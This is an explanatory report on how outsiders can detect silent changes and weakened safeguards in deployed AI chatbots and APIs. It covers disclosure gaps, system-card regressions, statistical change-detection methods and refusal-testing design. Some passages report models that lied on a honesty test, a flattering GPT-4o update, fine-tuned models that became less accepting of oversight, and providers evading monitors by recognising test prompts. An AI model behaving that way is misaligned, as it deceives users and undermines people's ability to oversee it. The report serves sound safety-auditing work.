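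Together AI also discloses how far it has rounded a model's weights to make the model cheaper to run. Heavy rounding can alter a model's answers. Abraham and Bucknall found no such disclosure at the other six hosts, even though some serve the same models. They conclude that the difference comes from what hosts choose to document. Together AI's example makes it hard to argue that disclosure is impractical.

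An old model snapshot occasionally remains available on another host after its developer retires it. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API in April 2026, but Amazon's Bedrock listed it for another 143 days. Researchers can use such a snapshot for a before-and-after test if they account for the host's own filters.

### Terms that restrict testing

If records are incomplete, testing the product is an alternative, but the terms of service can make that legally risky. By Abraham and Bucknall's count, six of the nine companies restrict benchmarking (running standard tests and comparing the results).

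The clearest ban comes from Cohere, whose terms of use prohibited access for "monitoring availability, performance or functionality" and for benchmarking (Cohere, 2022). Read literally, that wording rules out sending the same prompts every month to see whether a filter has weakened. Cohere repeated the ban in a 2025 agreement for its API, and it still forbids customers to use its services for benchmarking (Cohere, 2026). However, its *Usage Policy* allows limited exceptions for research, and the company says it encourages responsible safety work.

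The other five, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI, restrict using their services to build competing products. Abraham and Bucknall argue that such a clause could plausibly extend to benchmarking, so "six of nine" is a somewhat generous count of bans. A university team that counts medical disclaimers isn't building a rival chatbot, and many researchers have published tests of these companies' models. The risk is greater for a competitor. In July 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under such a clause, and the press reported that benchmarking was among the concerns.

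### Rules, prompts and release notes

Dated versions of OpenAI's Model Spec prove what the written rules were at the time, as with the self-harm text in the Raine case. They don't prove when a model began to follow those rules.

A published system prompt is more direct evidence about a product than a changelog or version name. Anthropic publishes dated prompts for its Claude apps, though they don't apply to the API, and xAI posts Grok's on GitHub. A line removed from one of these files is a documented change. But the published file may not include everything the model is given, as xAI's account of Grok's antisemitic posts suggests.

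Release notes are most useful when they name a change. A missing entry is harder to interpret because the company may not have known about the change. Willison quotes Ted Sanders of OpenAI, who defended the company's thin release notes by saying that training can be "more discovery than invention" and that staff often don't know exactly what will come out. Sanders added that OpenAI didn't want to give "false confidence with a shallow story". Those are fair reasons for not describing every side effect, but they don't explain leaving out a deliberate change, such as a new filter threshold.

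Company reassurances can also cover less than they seem to. In 2023, when users complained that OpenAI's models were getting worse, OpenAI employee Logan Kilpatrick replied that the API "does not just change without us telling you". Willison (2023) noted that this promise covered only the API, not ChatGPT, which probably changed far more often.

### A false alarm about medical advice

In early November 2025, LinkedIn posts and several news reports claimed that ChatGPT could no longer give medical or legal advice. The claims stemmed from OpenAI's October 29 usage policy update, which barred using its services for "tailored advice that requires a license" unless a licensed professional was suitably involved.

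OpenAI denied that the product had changed, saying that "model behaviour remains unchanged" (Kanchwala, 2025, *'No Change In Our Terms', ChatGPT Exec Denies Reports Of Restrictions*). Karan Singhal, who led its health AI team, wrote that ChatGPT had never been a substitute for professional advice but would still help people understand health and legal information.

The denial came from an interested party, but other evidence supports it. The Decoder's *ChatGPT’s behavior on medical and legal topics stays the same* checked OpenAI's policy changelog and archived copies, and found the line about licensed advice in earlier versions. OpenAI had updated the page to merge the rules for its products into one set. The best evidence on health is the chat histories that Roy Chowdhury and Garimella collected. They include many health conversations with GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, both released after the policy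 took effect, and show ChatGPT still answering health questions, in some cases too freely.

Brenda Leong, a lawyer quoted by Bloomberg Government, thought OpenAI meant the new wording to shift responsibility to users. If a company deleted a prohibition from its policy, readers could wrongly assume that its chatbot had become more permissive. Asking ChatGPT a few medical questions before and after October 29 would have shown whether its answers had changed.

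### Archives and watchdogs

Archived pages can preserve a policy's old wording when a company rewrites it without leaving a trace. One Open Terms Archive collection checks 56 documents from 12 AI services twice a day, but it began on November 11, 2025, thirteen days after OpenAI's change, so it does not record that change. An older Open Terms Archive collection, *Generative AI Contrib*, covered 48 services from September 2023 until December 2025. The Internet Archive goes back further but saves pages at irregular intervals, so it may show only that a sentence disappeared between two saved copies.

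Automatic comparison also picks up changes that don't matter. In July 2026, ConductAtlas (2026), a commercial tracker, logged a change to OpenAI's GPT-5 system card page. OpenAI had swapped one link in a list of related articles. ConductAtlas rated the change low severity, but a simple count of logged changes to safety documents would include it.

Other watchdogs compare what companies promise with what they do. The Midas Project (2025), which monitors AI companies, examined the commitments sixteen of them made at a 2024 summit in Seoul and found that most had failed to meet every part. Its Watchtower site tracks changes to companies' policies. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes one case on Watchtower. xAI had written that it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released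 Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%, and argued that the limit didn't apply to a coding model.

That is good evidence that xAI broke its promise or interpreted it very loosely. It isn't evidence that xAI removed a safeguard from an existing product, because Grok Code Fast 1 was new.

A few trackers record how models behave. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) tracked refusals over time on more than 400 social issues, in models from OpenAI and DeepSeek and in OpenAI's moderation filter. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, they report that their system can detect unannounced changes in company policy, which no archive of policy pages could do.

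### When a system card reports worse scores

System cards are the most informative of these records when they compare a new model with its predecessor, and some report that the new model did worse. OpenAI reported that the "thinking" version of GPT-5.1 had got worse at handling self-harm prompts with images. The clearest case is OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026), which covers the model that became ChatGPT's default in March 2026.

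| Acceptable replies in difficult conversations | GPT-5.1 Instant | GPT-5.2 Instant | GPT-5.3 Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 93.0% | 92.6% | 86.6% |
| Self-harm | 87.4% | 92.3% | 89.5% |
| Graphic violence | 88.9% | 85.2% | 78.1% |
| Violent wrongdoing | 96.2% | 96.5% | 92.6% |
| Nonviolent wrongdoing | 65.6% | 83.2% | 92.1% |
| Hate | 95.9% | 85.1% | 86.8% |
| Extremism | 100% | 97.9% | 98.1% |
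| Biology | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Plain average (calculated) | 90.9% | 91.6% | 90.5% |

The share of unacceptable replies on sexual content rose from 7.4% with GPT-5.2 to 13.4% with GPT-5.3. OpenAI acknowledged this regression and a smaller one on self-harm. It said the two declines on violence had low statistical significance, meaning they could easily be due to chance.

OpenAI chose these conversations because earlier models had handled them badly, so the failure rates are far higher than in ordinary use. It reported that it found no increase in poor replies about self-harm in trials with real users, and that ChatGPT has additional safeguards against sexual content. Those safeguards may have made up for the weaker model, but OpenAI gave no figures for the whole system. Software that uses the model through the API might not have those safeguards.

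The Decoder reported the worse scores and noted that OpenAI had promoted GPT-5.3 Instant as giving fewer unnecessary warnings and refusals. Training a model to hesitate less could well lower its scores, but this model also became much better at handling requests about nonviolent wrongdoing, which doesn't fit a general loosening. On sexual content, this is an announced loosening from one model to the next, with *measured* evidence from OpenAI itself.

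OpenAI stated in its summary that GPT-5.3 performs better on average than GPT-5.1, but a plain average of the eight categories in its table puts GPT-5.3 slightly lower. GPT-5.3 scores higher if the average also includes three tests that simulate long conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. Because the ranking depends on which tests are included, the score for the category a reader cares about is more useful than the average.

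Companies also edit system cards. In a copy of the GPT-5.3 card dated March 3, OpenAI listed "poorer emergency-triage behavior", a 10.1% decline, among the model's main weaknesses on health questions. The version on OpenAI's website describes the same decline as poorer behaviour "in seeking context before referral", with no mention of emergencies. It also specifies that OpenAI tested the model it shipped on February 26, a useful detail missing from the other copy. Neither version includes a list of changes. By September, OpenAI was documenting changes better. Its GPT-6 Astra card opens with a dated change log, which includes a correction to health scores distorted by a faulty test set-up.

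Comparing the same measure across several cards is unreliable, because OpenAI changes its test questions, graders and policies between them. Comparing two models within one card avoids that problem, but the older model's figures may not come from the version first launched. In its GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI took the figures for older models from "recent snapshots" instead. Suppose a model gave 95% acceptable replies at launch, a later update cut that to 88%, and its successor scored 90%. A card comparing the two current versions would show a two-point improvement, even though the rate had fallen five points since the first launch. To detect that drop, someone would need to have kept the original prompts and replies, and to grade the old and new replies by the same standard.

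## How can an outsider tell that a deployed model has changed?

An outsider can check for changes without relying on a company's changelog by sending a model the same prompts at intervals and comparing its replies. Researchers have built inexpensive, sensitive tests on this idea. They can reveal when a provider switched the model behind an alias, or check that a snapshot stays fixed. Because these tests detect any change in behavior, other tests are needed to find out whether the model has become less safe.

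### Why an unchanged model gives different replies

Comparing one old reply with one new reply isn't enough to tell whether a model has changed, because a language model normally picks each token (a word or part of a word) at random, based on the probability it gives every possible next token. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 1 the model draws from these probabilities unchanged, and at 0 it always picks the most likely token.

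Even at temperature 0, an unchanged model can give different replies to the same prompt. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an engineering post from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces this mainly to how busy the server is. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions affects the result. For example, if a computer adds 0.1 to a 1 followed by twenty zeros and then subtracts the huge number, it gets 0. If it subtracts the huge number from itself first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. A server handles many users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which its chips add numbers, so one person's reply can depend on how many other people are using the service.

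A tester has to compare the model's old and new replies and check whether they differ by more than chance would explain. A common method is a permutation test. The tester measures the distance between the two sets, then shuffles all the replies together, splits them at random into two groups and measures again, perhaps a thousand times. If only 1% of the shuffled distances are at least as large as the real one, the p-value is 0.01, meaning a difference that large would rarely arise by chance.

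Frequent testing needs a p-value threshold stricter than the usual 0.05. At that threshold, testing an unchanged model every hour would produce about 438 false alarms a year.

### Comparing whole replies

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a test that needs only the text of a model's replies. In the main set-up, the tester asks the model to continue 25 short passages from Wikipedia, in five languages. The tester collects about ten continuations per passage, each up to 50 tokens long, and does the same for the version to be compared.

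The test scores how similar two replies to the same prompt are by counting the positions where both have the same token. It then calculates a distance called the maximum mean discrepancy:

distance = average similarity among old replies + average similarity among new replies − 2 × average similarity between old and new replies

If nothing has changed, an old reply resembles a new one about as much as it resembles another old one, and the distance is close to zero. Suppose two old replies match in 12 positions on average, two new ones in 14, and an old and a new one in 9. The distance is then 12 + 14 − (2 × 9) = 8.

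With the false alarm rate set at 5%, the test Gao and colleagues used detected a median of 77.4% of changes in which they rounded a model's weights or added a hidden watermark to its text. It also detected every swap between different model families. When they trained a Llama model on computer code, the test detected the difference in its Wikipedia continuations more than half the time after only 42 training steps. Retraining a model to refuse less would probably also change its replies to unrelated prompts.

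"Model Equality Testing" checked 31 endpoints in summer 2024, where an endpoint is one model served by one host. All were supposed to be running Meta's Llama models, but 11 gave replies that didn't match those produced by the weights Meta had published. Each audit cost less than $1. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and Together AI's passed every one. The paper discloses that co-author Percy Liang co-founded Together AI and says the company did not see the results before publication.

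That audit compared hosts with a public original and did not follow any of them over time. OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the weights of GPT or Claude, so an outsider can only compare those models' current replies with ones saved earlier.

The test also works poorly when only some requests go to a different model. Cai, Shi and colleagues, in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), found that it did no better than chance when a host diverted 20% of requests. The test could therefore miss an update until its full release if the company first tries it on a small share of users, as OpenAI did with its flattering version of GPT-4o.

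### Comparing probabilities

Some APIs return log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to its top few tokens. With these, a tester doesn't need to estimate the probabilities from hundreds of replies. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues used them to build a very cheap test in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025).

The tester sends the single letter "x" and asks for one token in return, along with the log probabilities of the top 5 to 20 candidates. These numbers wobble slightly from one request to the next because of the rounding, so the tester repeats the request and averages each token's log probability. The statistic is the average size of the shift:

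S = (|shift of token 1| + |shift of token 2| + … + |shift of token n|) ÷ n

For instance, if three tokens' averages moved by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, S would be 0.3. A permutation test then shows how often chance alone would produce a shift that large.

Training usually alters all of a model's weights slightly, which affects its probabilities everywhere. The letter "x" therefore works even though it has nothing to do with safety or any particular subject. Chauvin and colleagues could detect a single step of fine-tuning (further training) on one example.

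The main obstacle is access. The researchers tried the endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to models from many hosts, and only 23% of those they could reach returned log probabilities.

### Prompts on the border

Several of the same researchers then developed Black-Box Border Input Tracking (B3IT), a method that needs only text (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, 2026). A border input is a prompt for which the model's two most likely next tokens are almost equally probable.

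Suppose the prompt is "maple", and an update slightly changes what the model is likely to say next. All the numbers below are invented.

| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "tree" | 40% | 41% |
| Probability of "syrup" | 40% | 39% |
| 50 replies at temperature 1 | About 20 "tree", 20 "syrup", 10 others | Almost the same |
| 50 replies at temperature 0 | About 25 "tree", 25 "syrup" | 50 "tree" |

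At temperature 1, a tester would need tens of thousands of replies to notice a shift of one percentage point. At temperature 0, the model always picks the most likely token. Before the update, tiny rounding differences determined whether that was "tree" or "syrup". After the update, the model picks "tree" every time, as long as the rounding differences are smaller than the new gap between the two tokens.

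Chauvin and colleagues prove a general version of this. As the temperature approaches zero, a small change to the model becomes easier to detect if two tokens are tied as the most likely, and harder if one token is clearly more likely than the rest.

The tester finds border inputs by sending many random one-token prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keeping those that get more than one answer. This took fewer than 1,500 requests on most commercial APIs. The tester then collects 50 replies to each of five border inputs as a reference.

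Each later check needs only three replies per prompt. The tester compares them with the original replies using the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the old and new shares of each answer. In the "maple" example, three "tree" replies give a distance of 0.5 from the original even split, while two "tree" and one "syrup" give about 0.17. The tester then averages the distances over the five prompts.

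Using several prompts prevents many false alarms. An unchanged model that is evenly split between two replies to a prompt will still give three identical replies a quarter of the time. If the prompts are independent, the chance of this happening on all five is about one in a thousand.

### How accurate are the tests?

To compare such methods, Chauvin and colleagues created TinyChange, a benchmark of small changes to models. It produces 58 altered versions of an open-weight model. Some are fine-tuned on real chatbot conversations for between 1 and 512 steps. Others have a fraction of their weights removed, or random noise added to their weights. The researchers applied it to five models, producing 290 altered versions.

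Each method's rating is its AUC, the probability that it scores a changed model higher than an unchanged one. Random guessing would have an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect test would have 1. The B3IT study used a wider range of changes and nine models, so the two studies' AUCs aren't directly comparable.

| Study | Method | AUC | Cost of hourly monitoring for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability study, 5 models | 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
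| | Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | $146 |
| | Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| B3IT study, 9 models | Model Equality Testing at temperature 0 | 0.88 | $67 |
| | B3IT | 0.90 | $2.20 |

*Costs at the price of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The $0.14 covers one request an hour and the $2.20 covers fifteen.*

B3IT matched the accuracy of the next best text-only method at about a thirtieth of the cost. On a budget of $2.20, Model Equality Testing scored 0.61, not much better than chance.

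Log-probability tracking was clearly more accurate than Model Equality Testing, but its lead over the algebra questions was within the margin of error. Its main advantage is its lower price. An earlier project that repeatedly ran ordinary benchmarks on five models stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

Every method had trouble detecting changes made with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training only a small set of added weights. In one model, a single LoRA step changed the weights about 3,000 times less than an ordinary fine-tuning step. A company could use LoRA to adjust a model's refusals, though it would probably need far more than one step.

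TinyChange is also limited as a guide to lost safeguards. All its models have 9 billion parameters or fewer, making them much smaller than leading commercial models. None of its changes was designed to alter refusals, so a high score shows only that a method is sensitive to small changes in the weights.

### What monitoring live APIs found

Chauvin and colleagues tracked 189 endpoints from ten providers with hourly requests for more than four months in 2025. To limit false alarms, they counted a change only when their test statistic was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes, but two seem to be duplicates because they appeared in both the free and paid versions of an endpoint.

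The rate was about 0.86 changes per endpoint per year. Fireworks had nine changes across 14 endpoints. The researchers found one change at xAI, on Grok 4, and none across 19 OpenAI endpoints, which is mildly reassuring for developers who use those endpoints.

Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models. Anyone using a hosted copy of such a model still depends on the host's software and settings. When the researchers asked providers about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

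In a shorter live trial, B3IT checked 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. One was Together AI's announced redirect of a Mistral model. The other seven have no confirmed cause, though two may reflect a similar swap of DeepSeek models.

Eight changes in that time amount to about 2.4 per endpoint per year, nearly three times the rate in the earlier study. The two studies used different endpoints and methods, so this doesn't show that changes became more common. Neither figure measures how often safeguards were weakened, because the researchers did not test how the changes affected refusals.

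### Alarms with harmless causes

A provider can set off these tests without changing the model. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called Stability Monitor, which sends 800 short requests every few hours and adds up the evidence of change over time. In December 2025 it raised an alarm about a model hosted by Parasail. Parasail confirmed that a machine had failed and that the company had switched to another hardware supplier.

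Some endpoints are too unstable to give a clear signal. In November 2025, nearly every check of the Kimi K2 model on the host DeepInfra set off an alarm, while checks of the same model on its developer's own service detected no change. An alarm on DeepInfra that month would therefore have been almost no evidence of a new model.

Chauvin and colleagues argue that providers should disclose any lasting change that affects replies, whatever its cause, because it can break software or make research impossible to repeat. That is reasonable for developers, but hardware changes are irrelevant to someone looking for lost safeguards. Since a hardware change can also trigger an alarm, an alarm is best treated as a reason to run a safety test that day.

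### Safeguards these tests can miss

When checking for removed safeguards, missed changes matter more than false alarms. A test that sends the prompt "x" or "maple" can't detect a change to a safeguard that those prompts never trigger. When Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology classifier in August 2026, the update could have left the model's reply to "x" unchanged. The same is true of Fable 5's short-lived hidden safeguard on AI development requests.

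Some methods deliberately ignore safeguards. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) identifies models by their answers to requests such as naming a random number between 1 and 100. It leaves out refusal rates so that changes in safety layers don't affect the comparison. That is sensible for checking whether a reseller is supplying the right model, but even a perfect match wouldn't show whether the model still refuses what it used to.

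A test that detects when one model has replaced another will sometimes detect an edited system prompt too, but an outsider can't count on it. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, developed such a test, which takes 250 requests and costs between $0.003 and $0.048 on the four models they priced, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. It was very good at detecting replaced models. They then kept the model the same and changed its instructions or settings. Claude Sonnet 5.5 still passed at least 69% of checks after minor changes, such as a neutral system prompt. GPT-6 Sol failed every check after large ones, such as an instruction to prefer the last option.

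Testers can partly solve this by choosing better prompts. Model Equality Testing works with any text. In *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), Zhang, Jiang and colleagues ran it on two collections of harmful requests as well as on maths and science questions. Used this way, it could detect a changed classifier or router. But the researchers warn that passing the test doesn't certify a service, because the result covers only the prompts the tester sent.

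Reasoning models cause a separate problem. B3IT needs the first token a model produces, and it failed on two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning. Bruckner excluded models whose hidden reasoning he could not switch off. Miao and colleagues turned reasoning off or down as far as each API allowed, so they tested a mode that many customers don't use.

Providers can also make monitoring harder, deliberately or not. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models accessed through OpenRouter, which ruled out monitoring them there with one-token requests. A provider that recognised the test prompts could keep answering them with the old model, although it would risk a scandal if anyone found out.

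Most of these methods don't work on consumer apps. ChatGPT users can't set the temperature or see log probabilities. Model Equality Testing needs only text, but someone would have to collect hundreds of replies from the app, where memory and personal settings can also affect the answers.

Organisations that keep records of a product's output can also check those records for changes. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) describes software that monitored an AI medical scribe, which drafts clinical notes, without sending it any test prompts. The software detected a model update from the drafts and the edits people made to them. The new drafts were more concise, so people had to cut unnecessary material less often. A clinic could use the same method to notice if warnings disappeared, but it would have to rule out a change in its patients or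 staff as the cause.

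## How can a tester show that protection has weakened?

A tester can show that a protection has weakened by sending a product harmful requests on different dates and finding that it now answers more of them, with an increase too large to be explained by chance or scoring errors. An outside group could run these tests on most chatbots with a few thousand prompts and ordinary API access. The group would also have to work out how large a change its tests could miss.

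### Choosing protections and writing prompts

A tester starts with a short list of specific protections, such as refusing to give suicide methods or telling users with chest pain to seek emergency care. Companies' safety documents are a good source, because a company can hardly dispute a standard it has published. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026) describes tests of Claude and GPT-5.5 against claims in such documents. The researchers gave the models harmful prompts from a public benchmark, then reworded the prompts the models refused and tried again. Rewording can remove a request's harmful intent, so they checked a sample of 150 reworded prompts by hand. Six of the claims (22%) were about a component or configuration in isolation from the deployed system, so an outsider can't check them by prompting the finished product.

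For each protection, a tester writes harmful prompts and harmless ones that resemble them. To test a biology filter, the tester might ask how to contaminate a salad bar with salmonella and how long to cook chicken to kill salmonella. Using only one kind of prompt can mislead, because a company can reduce refusals by loosening a filter or by making it more accurate.

| Refusals of harmful prompts | Refusals of harmless prompts | Likeliest explanation |
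|---|---|---|
| Fall | Fall | The company loosened the filter |
| Stay level | Fall | The filter became more accurate |
| Rise | Rise | The company tightened the filter |
| Fall | Stay level or rise | The filter became less accurate, or part of it broke |

Anthropic's 85% cut in Fable 5's biology fallbacks fits either of the first two rows.

A third set of prompts, ordinary questions about science or history, serves as a control. If the answers to these change as much as the refusals do, the cause is probably something general, such as a new server set-up.

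### Scoring every reply the same way

Before the first run, testers write down what counts as a refusal, a partial answer, a fallback to a weaker model and a full answer. They have to apply those definitions the same way every time, because the scoring method can affect the results more than any change in the product. *The Tokens Strike Back* (2026) compares two methods on one model's replies to unsafe prompts. A search for stock opening phrases counted 53.5% of the replies as refusals, while a classifier counted 97.5%. If testers used the phrase search, a company that only trained its model to stop opening with "I'm sorry" could appear to have removed many of its refusals.

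Testers should also read the replies that seem to have changed themselves. Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, gave small open-weight models the same prompts while varying how many requests the server processed together. A manual review of 63 apparent changes found that only 17 were real. The rest were scoring errors, such as counting a reworded refusal as a change. A tester who trusted the automatic scores would have reported nearly four times as many changes as the review confirmed, though the exact split is uncertain because only one person did the review.

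If the group uses an AI judge, it should run its own copy of an open-weight model, since a company could update a hosted judge without notice. It should also keep every reply so that it can rescore old and new replies with a better judge.

### Running the baseline twice

The tester runs the whole test twice before looking for changes. Any difference between the two runs shows how much the results vary when the product stays the same. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, calls this a null test. Kaplan notes that Chen, Zaharia and Zou, in their 2023 comparison of ChatGPT's models, found that the same version gave different answers from one run to the next 2.8% and 7.0% of the time.

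The two runs should take place at different times of day, because server load alone can change whether a model refuses. Kadadekar reran 55 prompts that had seemed sensitive to load, and 22 results flipped. None flipped under a setting that makes the calculation independent of how many requests the server handles together. Such flips were rare, at roughly 0.16% of results after manual review, so they can't explain a fall of several percentage points. They may not cancel out, though, since Kadadekar counted 159 flips towards refusal and 81 towards compliance across 15 models.

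### How many prompts?

Suppose a product refuses 95% of harmful prompts and the group wants to notice if that falls to 90%. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real fall, which statisticians call 80% power. The number of prompts it needs on each date is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.10) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 432

The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% false alarm rate and the 0.84 to the 80% power. The middle bracket measures how much yes-or-no results vary at each refusal rate, and the last term is the square of the fall in refusal rate. This is a simple case of a formula in Miller (2024), *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. *Outcome measurements in orthopedic* applies a slightly different version to the same percentages for repeat ankle surgery and gets 433 patients per group.

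| Fall to detect | Test | Prompts per date |
|---|---|---|
| 95% to 90% | 80% power, 5% false alarms | 432 |
| 95% to 90% | 95% power, 5% false alarms | 715 |
| 99% to 98% | 80% power, 5% false alarms | 2,316 |

The number of harmful requests that get through doubles in all three rows. But in the third row, where misses are rare, a tester needs over five times as many prompts to notice the change, so weakening is harder to detect in a well-protected product.

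The formula also assumes that the prompts are independent. Six rewordings of one question tend to succeed or fail together, so they carry less information than six separate questions. In Kaplan's data, this correlation multiplied the variance of a comparison by up to three. At three times the variance, 432 prompts made by rewording 72 questions would give about as much information as 144 independent ones.

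### Pairing the same prompts

A tester needs fewer prompts if they send the same ones on both test dates and compare the results prompt by prompt. Some prompts are easier to refuse than others, and pairing the results removes that source of variation.

Suppose the group sends 200 harmful prompts before and after an update, with these invented results:

| | Refused after | Answered after |
|---|---|---|
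| Refused before | 178 | 12 |
| Answered before | 2 | 8 |

Refusals fell from 190 of 200 prompts (95%) to 180 (90%). A test that ignores the fact that the same prompts were used both times gives a p-value of about 0.058, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. McNemar's test uses only the 14 prompts whose outcome changed, of which 12 were no longer refused and 2 were newly refused. If protection had not changed, each of these flips would have been equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 1.3% of the time. The paired test therefore detects the fall.

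If about 6% of prompts flip one way and 1% the other, a paired test needs about 218 prompts for 80% power, half as many as before. Asking each question several times and averaging the results also helps. Wang (2025) calculates in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that on a coding test with 164 questions, the smallest detectable difference between two typical models falls from 11 percentage points to 8 with pairing alone, and to between 2 and 4 with pairing and averaging.

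The share of prompts whose outcome flips is a useful statistic in its own right. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, define it for two consecutive versions of a system, *t* and *t* + 1:

D = Pr[g_t(x) ≠ g_{t+1}(x)]

Here g_t(x) is the outcome version *t* gives for request *x*, such as answering or declining. In the example, D is 14 ÷ 200, or 7%. Abbas and colleagues propose the statistic as a way to find requests that need inspection, and they have not tried it on a real product. It doesn't distinguish loosening from tightening, so 12 loosened and 2 tightened prompts give the same 7% as 7 of each. It also misses changes within an outcome category, as when a model still answers a medical question but no longer mentions a doctor.

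A flip rate means little without the second baseline run. If an unchanged model disagrees with itself on 7% of prompts, a tester should expect about 14 flips in 200. Those flips would still be suspicious if 12 of the 14 went in the same direction.

Individual results also matter when the average improves. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) calls an item a "negative flip" if the old version got it right and a better-scoring new version gets it wrong. The researchers found no universal way to predict which items will flip, so a tester has to rerun all of them.

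### A year of weekly tests

With a 5% false alarm rate, 52 weekly tests of an unchanged product produce on average 2.6 false alarms a year. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is about 93%. A group that monitors ten protections separately should expect 26 a year.

The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% by the number of tests, which gives a threshold of about 0.001 for each week. The chance of any false alarm during the year is then at most 5%. This stricter threshold requires a larger test, with 945 unpaired prompts instead of 432. Pairing reduces the number to about 478, which nearly offsets the increase.

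*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes free software that includes McNemar's test and two less strict corrections for multiple comparisons. Holm's method applies the strictest threshold only to the smallest p-value and relaxes it for each larger one. The Benjamini-Hochberg method limits the expected share of alarms that are false. Both need a complete set of results, so they suit a tester comparing many protections on one date better than one who must decide every Monday whether to raise an alarm.

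For continuous monitoring, *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) recommends e-values, which stay valid however often the tester checks them. An e-value works like the winnings from a series of bets. The tester starts with 1 and, with each prompt, bets that the refusal rate has fallen from 95% to 90%. Each refusal multiplies the total by 0.90 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.947, and each harmful answer multiplies it by 0.10 ÷ 0.05, or 2. The tester raises an alarm if the total reaches 20, which has at most a 5% chance of ever happening if the true rate is still 95%.

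After 100 prompts with 5 harmful answers, the total is about 0.19. With 10 harmful answers it is about 7.9, and after 200 prompts with 20 harmful answers it is about 62, well past the alarm threshold. The total shrinks while nothing changes, so if protection weakened in October, the total would first have to recover what it had lost since January. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) points to a variant, the e-detector, for changes that start at an unknown date.

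### Testing the test on known changes

Even with the right sample size, a tester can't be sure that the prompts would reveal a real change. To address this, Kaplan's study weakens models by known amounts and checks which changes the test detects.

Kaplan used two small open-weight models. Qwen3.5-9B can reason in writing before it replies, while Llama 3.1 8B always replies directly. Both models received three sets of prompts. The first tested whether the model would turn down extra resources or access that its task didn't need (self-interest), and the second tested whether it accepted being stopped or modified (oversight). Each of these two sets had 30 questions in six wordings. The third had 35 harmful requests from a public benchmark. Another model, Llama 3.3 70B, classified the replies.

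In the null test, Kaplan compared two samples of replies from each of 40 set-ups. On self-interest, the difference was statistically significant in 2 of the 40, as expected with a 5% false alarm rate. When the judge rescored replies, it gave the same label 98.5% of the time, and it contributed 2% to 16% of the noise in the comparisons where Kaplan separated the sources. Most of the rest came from randomness in the models, so a tester with money to spare would do better to add questions before improving the judge.

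Kaplan then trained copies of each model on 6,000 medical questions and answers, varying the share of subtly harmful answers from none to all. Kaplan compared these copies with one trained only on correct answers, to separate the effect of bad advice from that of any retraining.

| Harmful share of training answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
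| Qwen, reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Llama | not tested | not tested | −18.6 | −26.5 | −30.6 |

*Change in the share of acceptable answers on self-interest, in percentage points.*

Qwen looked unharmed with reasoning on until 90% of its training answers were bad, but the same weights gave far worse answers with reasoning off. When 75% of the training answers were bad, measurements of the model's internal activity had already moved 71% of the way to their value at 100%, so the training had changed the model even though its answers with reasoning on barely showed it. In a separate experiment, also at 75%, about 256 tokens of reasoning, often unfinished, cut the change from 20.9 points to 4.7.

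Kaplan doesn't know why reasoning has this effect. The training examples contained no reasoning, so they may mainly have changed how the model answers without reasoning. Reasoning may also restore some of the effect of the developer's original safety training. The reasoning was acceptable about as often as the answers, so Kaplan found little sign of a model planning something bad and then concealing it.

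An outside group should test every reasoning setting a product offers. If a company shortened its model's reasoning to save money, it could expose a weakness already in the weights without retraining the model or changing a filter.

The damage would not have shown up in an overall safety score either. In a preliminary run covering seven traits, the fully harmful version's combined score fell by 2.6 points, within the noise. But its scores fell by about 18 points on self-interest and about 16 on acceptance of oversight, though the oversight result was borderline.

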